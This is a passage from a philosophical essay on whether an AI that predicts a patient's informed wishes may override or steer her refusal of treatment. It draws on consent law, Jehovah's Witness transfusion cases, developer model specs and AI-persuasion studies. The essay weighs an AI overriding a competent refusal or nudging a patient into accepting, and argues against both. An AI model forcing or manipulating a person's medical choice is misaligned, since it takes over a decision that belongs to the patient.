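The fourth premise assumes that non-alienation always outweighs sovereignty. Some people would disagree from experience. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas severely burned and blinded Dax Cowart. His doctors treated him for more than a year despite his repeated requests to stop. He later became a lawyer and said he was happy to be alive, but he always maintained that they should have respected his refusal. His refusal did not rest on a false belief, since he understood his condition and predicted his disabilities fairly accurately. But his case shows that a person can be glad of the life that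 being overridden gave him and still think the decision was his to make. If an AI treated Miriam and she later thanked it, her thanks would be evidence that the treatment suited her values, but not that she had given permission.

An AI might hope to avoid the conflict by nudging Miriam into accepting, which means influencing her choice by how it presents the options. Enoch's later article, *How nudging upsets autonomy*, gives a reason to doubt that this would be harmless. He argues that a nudge can leave a person's sovereignty and non-alienation intact but break the connection between them. She has the final say and gets a life that fits her commitments, but her having the final say isn't why she gets that life. An AI that could predict Miriam's informed choice could probably also arrange the conversation so that she said yes.

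### Predictions for patients who cannot decide

Medicine already relies on estimates of what patients would want. Under the American doctrine of substituted judgment, a relative or a court decides for an incompetent patient by trying to work out what she would have chosen. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that relatives predicted patients' choices correctly only about 68 per cent of the time.

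In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues proposed using AI to better predict what a patient would choose when she can no longer say. They would train a language model on her own writing and records, such as emails, social media posts and earlier medical decisions. Earlier proposals relied on statistics about similar patients, and critics complained that this treated the patient as a sample of her group. Training a model on her own words at least addresses that complaint.

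The debate about these tools, still active in 2025 and 2026, has concerned whether a prediction can ever have the authority of a decision, and whether people have settled preferences about situations they have never faced. The case of Jehovah's Witnesses shows how quickly a predictor could go out of date. A model trained on a member's emails up to August 2026 would have learned that she refused red cells, but not whether this was only because her leaders required it.

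When a patient is unconscious, someone else has to decide for her, so these doubts are about whether a model would do better than a relative's guess or a doctor's opinion of her best interests. Earp and his colleagues designed their predictor to supply the choice she can't make. If she is awake and has just said no, there is no missing choice to supply, however accurate the predictor is. Accepting the fourth premise would mean using the same kind of prediction to override the choice she has made.

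Miriam's considered refusal is more than evidence about what she wants. When she refuses, she also exercises an authority, as she does when she votes or turns down a proposal of marriage. A returning officer who could predict every vote perfectly would still have to count the ballots. A supporter of override can object that if a model of Miriam describes her more accurately than she can describe herself, a few seconds of speech shouldn't outweigh a lifetime of evidence about her. Sometimes they shouldn't, as when a panicking patient shouts "no" at a needle she has agreed to, but that isn't a considered refusal.

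### When there is no time to talk

The best case for override removes as many of these difficulties as possible. Owen is stung by a wasp and his throat begins to close. He will die in a minute or two without adrenaline, and a medic has a syringe of it that will save him. Owen pushes the syringe away because he has read that adrenaline is fatal to people with his blood type, which is false. A helicopter overhead is so loud that he can't hear anything the medic says.

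The medic should inject Owen. His only reason for refusing is a factual error that ten seconds of conversation would correct if he could hear. He wants to live, and refusing serves nothing else he cares about. His situation is as close as medicine comes to Mill's bridge. Even the law might allow the injection, because he has not had adequate information, nobody can give it to him, and a man who is suffocating may not have capacity. So in at least one kind of case, what a person would choose if he knew the facts should prevail over what he seems to be choosing.

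Very little of this depends on superior intelligence, since any competent medic knows what adrenaline does. An AI might identify more such cases because it would recognise more errors, and faster, but each case would have to resemble Owen's in the other respects too.

A defender of override will still say that a bleeding Jehovah's Witness resembles Owen, except that changing her mind would take longer. She might give up her belief about blood after three years of studying the Bible with a patient and honest teacher, but she has only three hours. If lack of time excuses the medic, why doesn't it excuse the AI?

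Owen would learn one fact in ten seconds and otherwise stay the same. The Witness would learn many facts in three years of study, but she would also gain new habits, new friends and a different idea of whom to trust, and she might reasonably not want to become that person. She also knows that the people around her think she is wrong, and she has decided what to do about it. Owen has never had the chance to decide, because he doesn't know that the people around him think he is wrong.

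The shortage of time is also partly avoidable. No one could have predicted Owen's wasp, but an AI that expected to treat Witnesses in emergencies would know years in advance that the question would arise. Before any emergency, it could ask each of them what they would want done if they turned out to be mistaken about blood.

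## Whether to correct the belief

An AI that may not treat Miriam against her will can still tell her that she is mistaken. Doctors correct patients' mistakes about medicine every day, and the law often requires them to. It is less clear whether they should question a patient's religion. Physicians, philosophers and Jehovah's Witnesses debated this in the 1990s, and much of their argument applies to an AI.

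### What doctors have to tell a patient

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a baby in Lanarkshire, Scotland. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, and there was a 9 or 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this because she thought most diabetic women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she believed would not be in their interests. The shoulders did stick, and the baby went without oxygen for several minutes and developed cerebral palsy.

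In *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make a patient aware of the material risks of a treatment they recommend and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would.

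Under the second half of that test, the trial results are significant if Miriam's doctor knows that she fears dementia, even though most patients might never ask about it. The judges also said that the doctor's role involves a dialogue that should leave the patient understanding the likely benefits and risks. A doctor who heard Miriam refuse because of dementia and only wrote the refusal down would not have had that dialogue.

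Rena Truman, a young Californian, saw the same family doctor from 1963 to 1969 and repeatedly turned down a Pap smear, a test for cervical cancer. She sometimes said she could not afford it, and he offered to let her pay later, but he never told her what might happen if she went without it. She died of cervical cancer at 30. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), a case her children brought, California's Supreme Court held that a doctor who recommends a test must also explain the material risks of refusing it. By that standard, Miriam's doctor should tell her roughly how many healthy years she is giving up, even in version E, where she has made no mistake.

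Doctors have met their duty to inform once the patient understands what they told her, even if she doesn't believe it. *Montgomery* and *Truman* did not need to explore this limit. *Premature consent and patient duties* reports a distinction between having been informed, which means that the patient was told and understood, and being informed, which means that she also believes it. The article adds that some facts matter so much that a doctor should go further and try to correct "even a resolutely held false belief", and gives the risks of a clinical trial as an example. For Miriam's fear of dementia, that would mean asking why she doubts the trials instead of repeating the same information.

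None of this obviously requires a doctor to discuss God. Montgomery's obstetrician and Truman's doctor each withheld a medical fact, and both knew much more about medicine than their patients did.

### Reasoning with Jehovah's Witnesses

The philosophers Savulescu and Momeyer argue in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?* (1997) that a doctor's duty extends to the patient's reasoning. In their view, doctors give patients information to help them hold true beliefs about their choices, but this only works if patients also think about the information rationally. They conclude that doctors who care whether patients have the facts should also care how patients reason about them.

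On their view, a choice can be autonomous without being sensible. A smoker may accept that cigarettes will probably shorten his life, want a long life, and light one anyway. His choice is irrational, but it can still be autonomous because his belief about cigarettes is rational. If a Jehovah's Witness believes God forbids accepting blood, refusing it makes sense, but they consider that belief irrational and think it makes her refusal less autonomous.

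Bock sets out their two charges against the belief. The first is that Witnesses hold it without regard to evidence, since they read the Bible too literally and ignore its history and the disagreements between its books. The second is that it is inconsistent with other things Christians accept, such as drinking wine as Jesus's blood at communion and Paul's teaching that believers should live by faith and not be slaves to the law.

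Bock answers the second charge fairly easily. Witnesses think the wine is only a symbol. Paul was warning the Galatians against people who wanted to circumcise them, not abolishing every rule, and he himself carried the decree about blood to the converts. On the first charge, Bock argues that a reasonable person can hold a belief firmly despite unanswered objections. Scientists do this with good theories, because anyone who investigated every anomaly would get little else done. An ordinary Witness may also defer to scholars she has reason to trust, just as people who have never studied physics defer to physicists.

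He concedes, though, that a religious group is not rational if it threatens to expel members for discussing its teachings with outsiders, and he cites Muramoto's report that the Witnesses did this. This also weakens his comparison with physics. A physicist who doubts an accepted theory may have trouble getting funding, but she doesn't risk losing contact with her family, as an expelled Witness may.

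Bock, whose dissertation *Medically Valid Religious Beliefs* (2012) covers several religions, objects mainly to making rationality a condition of consent. Any test strict enough to exclude Jehovah's Witnesses would probably exclude many non-religious patients, who have not tested their beliefs against the best opposing arguments either. But he also argues that doctors who override a religious request and doctors who grant it may both fail to engage with what the patient believes. He thinks respect means trying to understand her beliefs and then holding them to the standards of reason that apply in any public discussion.

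Savulescu and Momeyer think a Witness's refusal is not autonomous, while Bock thinks it can be, but their positions are close in practice. All three would talk to the patient and then leave her untreated if she still refused. *Responding to Religious Reasons in Medicine* (2003), another dissertation about Witnesses, lists a third option besides coercing patients and simply respecting their right to decide. It calls this option respectful but critical toleration, a phrase that fits both positions.

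### Muramoto's private conversation

The American physician Osamu Muramoto, in *Bioethics of the refusal of blood by Jehovah's Witnesses* (1998), proposed a way for doctors to try to correct the belief. He had noticed that doctors often feel they must comply without question once a patient gives a religious reason. He suggested that the doctor meet the patient in strict confidence and, without any pressure, raise questions about misinformation and faulty reasoning in the doctrine on blood. The doctor would then fully honour whatever she decided. Muramoto called this "rational non-interventional paternalism", though "paternalism" is an odd word for a policy that always leaves the final decision to the patient. He expected it to help only some patients.

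David Malyon, who worked with the denomination's hospital liaison committees, replied in *Transfusion-free treatment of Jehovah's Witnesses* (1998). He took Muramoto to be saying that six million Witnesses did not mean what they said, and cited their long record of standing by their principles as proof that they did. He complained that Muramoto had relied on disenchanted former members. He also suggested that faith transcends rationality. This is hard to reconcile with the denomination's own booklet, which argues its case verse by verse.

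Donald Ridley, a lawyer for the denomination, objected to Muramoto's further proposal that congregations should neither ask nor be told what treatment a member had accepted. Ridley thought this would encourage hypocrisy. He argued that people who had freely joined a religion and agreed to its rules could not expect to break them and remain members in good standing. He added that Witnesses believe God sees everything they do, whether or not anyone else knows.

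In reply, Muramoto pointed out that many members grew up in Witness families and accepted baptism as minors. He also gave an example of people making great sacrifices for a rule they could not explain. Until 1995 the denomination told young men to refuse both military service and any civilian work, such as hospital work, that a government offered in its place. Thousands went to prison. According to Muramoto, letters from the denomination's branch offices admitted that most of these men did not understand the reason for the rule. The leaders then left the matter to individual conscience.

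The prison example is a better reply to Malyon than to Ridley. Standing firm shows that people are sincere, but not that they have understood the rule or would have chosen it, nor that they lacked the right to follow it. The example does suggest that a doctor can learn something by asking, since a Witness might say "I've never really understood it, but I'd lose my family," which a signed card would not reveal.

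She will only say it in private, and Muramoto had reason to stress confidentiality. A 1987 article from the denomination imagined a Witness named Mary who worked in a hospital and learned from the records that another member had had an abortion. The article encouraged her to tell the elders, though this would have been illegal in many places. The denomination said in September 2026 that congregations would stay out of decisions about red cells, but a patient may still worry about her husband. An AI that stores her questions on a shared family tablet would offer her less privacy than a doctor talking to her alone.

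Another problem for a doctor who wanted to follow Muramoto's advice is that he would know very little about the Acts of the Apostles. He could misstate the doctrine, lose the patient's trust, and leave her more certain of her belief. An AI could accurately explain both Ford's and the Witnesses' readings of the decree, and show the patient what members of her own faith had written on each side.

### Whether a false belief makes a choice less autonomous

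Savulescu and Momeyer want doctors to correct a patient's false beliefs because they think such beliefs reduce the patient's autonomy. In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* (2024), the philosopher James Stacey Taylor calls this the Standard View and rejects it.

He first gives a case that seems to support it. Courtney agrees to store a friend's antique skis. She would never store anything that had belonged to a dictator, but neither woman knows that the skis were Stalin's. According to the Standard View, Courtney's choice is not fully autonomous, because she set out to store harmless old skis and ended up doing something she had ruled out.

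Taylor replies with the case of Seamus, a Scot who has only seen raccoons in Disney cartoons and thinks they are the size of chipmunks. In America he sees some ordinary raccoons, takes them for monsters, and calls the police. He would not have called if he had known how big raccoons are. But Taylor thinks that whether Seamus directed his own action must depend on facts about Seamus, not on how big raccoons are. He also thinks a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood and a Catholic who accepts it can both be fully autonomous, although at least one of them is wrong about the Bible.

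This argument is inadequate as it stands. Whether Seamus *knows* how big raccoons are also depends on raccoons, but no one concludes that knowledge is a matter of zoology. A defender of the Standard View can say that governing one's life is likewise a relation between a person and the world.

Taylor has a better argument. Suppose someone agrees to go out with Jill without knowing that Jack, whom they would have preferred, is also available. On the Standard View, that choice would not be fully autonomous. But people almost always lack some fact about a better option, so very few of their choices would be fully autonomous. Taylor concludes that the Standard View confuses being autonomous with being successful.

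Taylor does think that ignorance can undermine consent. A patient whose religion forbids deliberately cutting human skin agrees to a lung biopsy, thinking it only involves a tube down her throat. She made her own decision, but when she wakes up with an incision, she can truthfully say she never consented to one. Taylor's reasoning here concerns consent rather than refusal, and it would not justify overriding Miriam, because even a defective refusal is not consent.

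If Taylor is right, Miriam's refusal in version A is already her own, so correcting her would not restore her autonomy. The doctor still has a good reason to correct her, because Miriam wants to avoid dementia and live a long time, and the truth would help her do both. This reason is weaker in version C, where she has shown no sign of wanting anyone's opinion about God.

### What developers tell their models

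In its first Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, OpenAI told them not to try to change anyone's mind. In one example, a user insisted that the earth is flat. The model was supposed to say that the evidence shows otherwise, add that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, and not argue further. OpenAI dropped that rule when it rewrote the document in 2025, and told its models to help users seek the truth without pursuing an agenda of their own.

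Under the 2025 rules, a model may not mislead a user by lying or by deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding. If the direction of a conversation seems to conflict with the user's own long-term goals, the model should say so briefly and respectfully. Once the user understands the concern, the model should respect their decision. This is fairly close to what the law requires of Miriam's doctor in version A.

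Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to share relevant information by default and to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". When a choice is legal and dangerous only to the person making it, Claude should generally favour that person's autonomy. The document says Claude should generally speak plainly when the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the earth, even if the answer is unwelcome. When informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, Claude should offer balanced information and usually not volunteer its own opinion. It can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it.

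These rules would have Claude correct Miriam about dementia and her church, but not about God or the self. But Anthropic wrote them for a model that doesn't know whether God exists. For an AI that did know, the rule about contested questions would need a different justification, because the evidence would be ambiguous to everyone except the AI. One possible justification is that the AI couldn't share its evidence, so Miriam could only take its word for it.

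Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written about people in Miriam's position. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he predicted that AI could help double the human lifespan, he described an "opt-out problem", in which people turn down the benefits of AI much as some people refuse vaccines. He feared that those least able to make good decisions might reject the technologies that would help them decide better, and fall further behind. He didn't think it was ethical to coerce them, but he hoped to improve people's understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. He was also reassured that most people eventually adopt new health technologies when the choice is their own.

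Better science education is the right remedy for version A. It would achieve little in versions C and D, where Miriam already understands the biology, and nothing in version E. Amodei's comparison with vaccine refusal suggests that he was mostly thinking of people who have their facts wrong. An AI that thought of refusal this way might assume that the Miriam who values a natural lifespan had misunderstood the treatment, and keep explaining it to her.

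### How well AI conversations change beliefs

Researchers have tested whether talking to an AI can correct a false belief, mostly with conspiracy theories. The best-known experiment is Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand's *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024). About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. Some had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds by answering that evidence, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

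In a follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2025), the same researchers varied the model's instructions to find out why this worked. The conversations still worked under most instructions, but not when the model had to argue without facts and evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that the conversations worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. These results suggest that people were responding to the evidence and not simply deferring to a machine.

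A 20 per cent fall is impressive for a short conversation, but most believers still believe afterwards. Someone who started 80 per cent sure would end up about 64 per cent sure. If Miriam in version A became that much less afraid of dementia, she might accept the treatment or might still think the risk too high. A Witness who became 20 per cent less sure that she would lose everlasting life by accepting blood would still have a very strong reason to refuse it.

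None of these experiments asked people to reconsider a command from God, or involved patients who were refusing treatment. The closest medical evidence is about vaccines. Neil Sehgal and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. A conversation of about three minutes with a chatbot raised their stated intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no message. But ordinary written public health material worked at least as well, and its effect was still present at 45 days, while the chatbots' effect had faded after 15.

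The vaccine result should lower expectations for version A, since it concerns a medical fear and a decision about the future. It also suggests that the AI might help Miriam by giving her something to read and time to read it. But the chatbots in that trial were much weaker than today's models, and three minutes is not long to discuss a fear someone may have had for years.

Greater persuasive power would also bring a risk of misleading people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering more than 700 political issues. The models persuaded best when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. So the earlier finding that people respond to evidence is only partly reassuring, because they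 also respond to claims that only look like evidence. If Miriam changed her mind after a conversation with the AI, that alone would not show that it had given her good reasons.

### What to tell Miriam

In version A, the AI should raise the subject itself. It should tell her that the trials found no increase in dementia, ask what led her to believe otherwise, and respond to that. It should also show her how to check what it says, for example by reading the trials or asking a doctor who has no connection with the AI. If she understands all this and still refuses, the AI should stop. It could reasonably return to the subject if a new trial appeared, but it should not keep bringing it up.

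Besides politeness, there is a practical reason to stop trying to correct the belief: a tireless AI could eventually get a yes from many people who only wanted it to leave them alone. Lord Donaldson worried about patients who refuse treatment for the sake of a quiet life, and a patient who accepts it for the same reason has not chosen freely either.

In version B, the AI should volunteer what the church teaches, as her doctor should, and suggest that she ask her bishop, who, unlike an AI, can speak for the church. It shouldn't add that she now has no reason to refuse, because she may still feel that she shouldn't do something her church permits.

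Version C is harder. The AI can correct her mistakes about ordinary facts, such as the date of a text or what a Greek word meant. It can also ask whether she would like to hear how other members of her faith read the passage she relies on, which is roughly Muramoto's method. But it should not tell her, unasked, that no God forbids the treatment. If she sincerely asks whether God forbids it, the AI should answer truthfully, explain as much of its reasoning as she can follow, and admit which parts she would have to take on trust. It should not pretend to be ignorant, though present-day models could truthfully say that they don't know.

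Even offering to discuss the question can reveal the AI's answer. If the AI asks "Would you like to know what I think about God?" only when it thinks a patient is wrong, a sharp patient will guess that it disagrees. To avoid this, it would have to make the same offer to everyone, including the atheist who accepts the treatment without hesitation.

In version D, Miriam's view about who would exist after the treatment may be partly based on medical assumptions. She might think that treated patients lose their memories, or wake up with different tastes and no affection for their children. The AI should correct any such assumption without waiting for her to ask. If she knows the facts and still thinks the treated person would be someone else, it can offer her the philosophical arguments. She is in a better position than in version C because she can examine the arguments herself and reject any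 step that seems wrong. If the AI knows that there is no answer to whether the treated person would be her, it should tell her so when she asks, but it shouldn't present this as a reason to accept the treatment.

In version E there is nothing to correct. The AI may check that she knows the extra years would be healthy ones, since people who say they don't want to live to 150 are often imagining 70 years in a nursing home. If that is what she imagines, she is in version A. If she simply thinks a life should end at about the usual time, the AI can discuss the idea with her as long as she enjoys it. An AI that strongly prefers longer lives would be tempted to find a mistake in what she said. Almost anyone's explanation of their values contains a mistake, and pointing it out would not show that the value depends on it.

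### Authority, loss of faith and silence

One objection to correcting people is that they may only exchange one authority for another. If Miriam gives up her bishop's opinion because an AI contradicts it, she may understand no more than she did before. Bock's defence of deference also applies to the AI, if it has a good record. But a single AI might advise a billion people, where a bishop advises only a diocese. If the AI were wrong about something, they would all be wrong together, with nobody left to disagree and perhaps notice the error. This is a reason for the AI to give people evidence they can check, and to refer them to other sources, whenever evidence exists. In version C, the AI may have no evidence that Miriam can use, which is one reason to wait until she asks.

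Another objection is that losing a faith can be a serious harm. Bock's dissertation quotes the philosopher Michael Wreen, who argues that religion gives a person a sense of identity and reconciles her to the world and her own limitations. He concludes that a religious belief is not on a par with a belief about red objects. A Witness who stopped believing might also lose her friends and family. If the AI talked Miriam out of her religion so that she would accept the treatment, she might live with the loss for an extra century.

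Savulescu complained that giving religious beliefs special weight discriminates against atheists. Robert Orr and Leigh Genesen, who had defended religious requests for treatment, replied in *Medicine, ethics and religion*. According to Bock, they widened their definition of religion to include atheism and other worldviews. That seems the right response, because the harm comes from losing a belief someone has built a life around, and a committed communist could suffer it too. This harm hardly arises in version A, where the belief is about a side effect, since people don't build their lives around beliefs like that.

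The harm supports letting Miriam choose whether to have the conversation. This is a better reason for restraint than Yudkowsky's general advice against an AI arguing with people, because it doesn't require the AI to keep quiet when she wants an answer. But the harm does not justify deceiving her. The judges in *Montgomery* allowed doctors to withhold information that would seriously damage a patient's health, but warned them not to use this exception to prevent a choice they disliked. An AI that hid what it knew to protect Miriam's faith would be deciding for her what she could bear, much as the obstetrician in that case decided what diabetic women should hear about.

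The remaining objection is that saying nothing can be deception. Taylor describes three doctors who prescribe the same blood pressure drug, which can cause impotence, to patients who have said they won't take anything that does. The first doctor lies about the risk so that her patient will take the drug. The second doesn't know about the risk. The third knows, but out of laziness hands over a list of side effects that happens to leave it out, and would tell the truth if her patient asked. Taylor thinks only the first doctor has taken over her patient's decision, because only she set out to control it.

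The third doctor still behaved badly, and a court applying *Montgomery* would probably find her negligent. But Taylor's distinction is useful for an AI. The AI is controlling Miriam if it keeps quiet about God to get the decision it wants, whichever decision that is, but not if it keeps quiet because it leaves religion to her, and would answer if she asked.

Miriam might still take the AI's silence as agreement, because people tend to assume that an adviser they know to be very well informed would speak up if they were making a terrible mistake. The AI can prevent this by telling everyone at the start that it corrects medical errors without being asked but discusses religion only on request, and that its silence about someone's religion doesn't mean it agrees.

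Suppose the AI tells Miriam this, and she never asks. She refuses the treatment because she thinks God forbids it, and dies at 86. The AI knew something that might have given her another lifetime, and anyone who cared about her would find that hard to accept. But she knew she could ask. The judges in *Montgomery* thought a patient was entitled not to hear about the risks of her treatment, just as she may ignore the leaflet in her medicine box.

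## How far enhancement resembles a blood transfusion

Most of the law on competent refusal comes from cases about people who were bleeding or gravely ill. Someone could accept all the rulings on blood transfusion and still think they have little bearing on a healthy woman who turns down an extra lifetime. Miriam's refusal differs from a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood in at least five ways, most of which strengthen her claim.

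### Health, time and the size of the benefit

Miriam's good health strengthens her claim. A state has the most reason to preserve a life when someone is about to die, and courts have let competent adults refuse treatment even then. If Miriam's doctor does nothing, she will probably live as long as most people do, so he can't justify forced treatment as a rescue.

Miriam's doctor also usually has time to ask her again. When English judges consider a transfusion for someone under 18, they first ask whether the decision can wait and then weigh the patient's interests, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors)* (2021), a summary of two appeals by young Witnesses. The appeal judges also doubted that doctors have any emergency power to give treatment that a competent patient has foreseen and refused. Miriam's doctor can come back next year, so he doesn't need to guess what she would say.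 But a single refusal from her is also less final than a dying Witness's, and he may fairly raise the subject again if something changes.

The longer Miriam waits, the less extra life she can gain. Suppose the treatment halves the speed of ageing from the day it starts, and she would otherwise die at 86. Starting at 40 would double her remaining 46 years, and starting at 70 would double her remaining 16, so each year of delay loses her one year of extra life. A Witness who needs blood tonight will die if she waits until morning, whereas Miriam loses a little at a time and can stop the loss whenever she changes her mind. An AI should tell her about this loss, but it is too gradual to justify treating her before she agrees.

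Blood and further treatment might have given the elderly Mrs W five to ten years, while an enhancement might give a young adult a century. Anyone who thinks a large enough benefit justifies force therefore has a stronger case for overriding Miriam's refusal than Mrs W's. But courts have not set a number of years above which a competent refusal fails. When more is at stake, they examine more carefully whether the patient can decide, as Lord Donaldson recommended. A very large benefit would justify several careful conversations with Miriam. The extra years would also come on top of a full life, and many people think it is worse to lose 40 years that a person expected than to miss 80 that nobody had ever had.

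A dead Witness can't change her mind, which is a good reason to give blood when nobody can find out what she wanted. Miriam can change her mind about refusing for decades, but she couldn't reverse a treatment that permanently altered her cells, so any doubt about her wishes would be a reason not to give it. If the treatment were a daily pill, forcing one dose on her would do less lasting harm, but it would still be battery, and it would achieve little unless someone forced the later doses on her too.

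### When the treatment changes the belief

In *Re J (Blood Transfusion)* (2024), a 17-year-old Jehovah's Witness told an English judge that he would feel "violated" and "tormented" if he woke from surgery to find that doctors had given him blood. His evidence was useful because a transfusion would not have changed his religion. A Witness who has been given blood judges what happened by much the same standards as before, so her anger or relief is evidence of whether her doctors served her well.

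Unlike a transfusion, a drug that sharpened Miriam's mind might also end the belief that made her refuse. She might then thank whoever had treated her, but her thanks would prove little if the treatment had produced them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul illustrates the problem with a woman whose friends have all become vampires. They tell her that it is wonderful and that she can't understand it until she tries it. She can't simply take their word for it, because becoming vampires may have changed what they care about.

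Miriam's approval is strong evidence that the treatment served her only if she would have been much less likely to approve had it not. Suppose 99 per cent of patients approve afterwards if the treatment served their earlier values, and 97 per cent approve even if it didn't, because it makes people content. Her approval then multiplies the odds that it served her by 99/97, or about 1.02, which is almost no change. A complaint would be much more informative. Only 1 per cent of well-served patients complain, against 3 per cent of the others, so a complaint cuts the odds to a third. An AI should therefore pay close attention to the few patients who complain, even if nearly all the others are delighted.

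In version D, her approval wouldn't help at all, because the treated person will say she is Miriam whether she is still Miriam or Miriam has ceased to exist and someone else has her memories.

A change of belief can still be an improvement. A child who gets her first glasses changes her mind about whether distant trees have leaves because she can see better. An enhanced Miriam might likewise notice a real flaw in her old reasoning. To distinguish this from a drug that merely makes people less devout, researchers could test volunteers on questions with known answers. The treatment would probably be improving their judgment if overcautious people became bolder and reckless people more careful, but if everyone moved in the same direction regardless of the right answer, it would probably be altering their temperament. Researchers could also check whether treated people can explain their new views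 in a way that convinces some untreated people. Neither test would settle much about God, since a drug could improve someone's reasoning about everything else and still bias her on that subject.

Miriam might also refuse because she foresees that enhancement would change her belief. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He fears that he will grow conservative with age, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. A believer who declines enhancement in order to remain a believer is likewise trying to protect her present values from a later self who may not share them. Showing her that her church permits the treatment would not remove that reason. She has a strong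 claim to decide what happens to her own mind, though a critic can fairly object that she is protecting her belief from anything that might correct it. Anyone who wants to override her can no longer justify it by saying that she will be glad afterward.

### Children and young people

Courts treat children differently from adults. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the child labour conviction of Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness whose nine-year-old niece and ward had helped her distribute religious literature. Justice Wiley Rutledge wrote that parents may become martyrs themselves but are not free "to make martyrs of their children" before the children can choose. The Witnesses had no doctrine on blood at the time, according to Bioethics Today, but judges later relied on Rutledge's principle in transfusion cases. Social workers in San Diego obtained emergency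 orders to transfuse Angelica Niebla at 12 and again at 15, against her parents' wishes, and a federal appeals court rejected the family's constitutional claims in 1992.

Teenagers may have firm convictions of their own. The Supreme Court of Canada's *A.C. v. Manitoba (Director of Child and Family Services)* (2009) concerned a devout Jehovah's Witness, aged 14 years and 10 months, who was bleeding internally from Crohn's disease. Some months earlier, she had signed a directive refusing blood, but a judge ordered transfusions. Manitoba's law presumed that the views of a patient aged 16 or over should prevail if she understood the decision. For younger patients, it let judges order treatment that was in their best interests.

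The majority upheld the law but read it as a sliding scale, on which a young person's views count for more as she matures and a more dangerous choice requires closer scrutiny. If the judge is persuaded that she is mature enough, her views should prevail. To assess her maturity, the judge should consider whether her views are stable and reflect her core values, and whether her family or an illness affects her independence. The majority did not tell judges to consider whether her religious beliefs are true.

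English judges have been more willing to overrule older teenagers. E, who had appendicitis, and F, a 17-year-old who had torn his spleen in a motorbike accident, were competent Jehovah's Witnesses who refused blood. Judges declared in advance that doctors could transfuse them to prevent death or serious injury, though neither needed it. The Court of Appeal upheld both declarations in 2021. It held that there is no presumption in favour of a mature minor's choice, and that judges must balance the preservation of life against personal autonomy. The court also said that these decisions become the patient's "absolutely" at 18.

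J was five months short of 18 when he needed surgery for a blocked kidney. His surgeon had performed more than 190 similar operations and could not recall transfusing anyone. J said that if there was a risk of doctors giving him blood, he would have only a temporary drainage tube fitted and wait until he was 18 for the rest of the surgery. Mr Justice Cobb declared that the surgeons could lawfully withhold blood even if J might die without it. Wheeler (2024) writes in *Jehovah's Witnesses* that this was perhaps the first time in English law that a young person's own refusal of blood had prevailed. J had the operation and recovered well.

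Judges uphold an adult's refusal of a transfusion because the adult has authority over their own body. If they upheld it because they couldn't tell whether God forbids transfusions, the same ignorance should stop them from ordering one for a nine-year-old, yet they order it. Turning 18 gave J authority over his body without making his religion any likelier to be true. This is good evidence that the adult rule would still apply to an AI that knew the truth about God.

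If Miriam also refused the treatment for her healthy eight-year-old son, Jonah, *Prince* would probably count against her less than it might seem to, even though Jonah hasn't chosen her church or a natural lifespan. Judges have mostly overruled parents to protect children from death or serious harm, and a life expectancy of 86 is not an injury by present standards. Parents regularly turn down advantages for their children that matter less than that protection.

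The simplest answer is to let Jonah decide when he is 18, if the treatment can wait. On the earlier assumptions, he would lose 10 of the 78 extra years by starting at 18 instead of 8. Waiting would respect what Joel Feinberg called a child's right to an open future, which means that adults should not close off important choices before the child can make them.

A treatment that worked only before puberty would be a harder case, because either decision would close off an option. A court would have more reason to overrule Miriam in version A, where her mistake about dementia does Jonah no good, than in version E, where she is raising him according to her own view of a good life. If the treatment also affected his later beliefs, his adult opinion might not settle whether she had been right. He might grow up to share her faith if untreated and reject it if treated, and be content either way. Ordinary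 upbringing creates the same difficulty, which is one reason to be slow to overrule a parent about either upbringing or treatment.

### What the vaccination cases allowed

Compulsory vaccination is the closest legal precedent for a treatment that a state wants healthy people to accept. In 1902, while smallpox was spreading, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered vaccination for everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated in the previous five years. Henning Jacobson refused a free vaccination. According to an introduction to *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, he insisted that vaccines had no medical value and might infect him, a position close to Miriam's in version A. The trial judge excluded his evidence as immaterial, and the court later fined him five dollars and ordered him held until he paid.

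In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a compulsory vaccination law for adults who were medically fit to be vaccinated. Jacobson was fined but not vaccinated by force, so the ruling is weak authority for forced vaccination.

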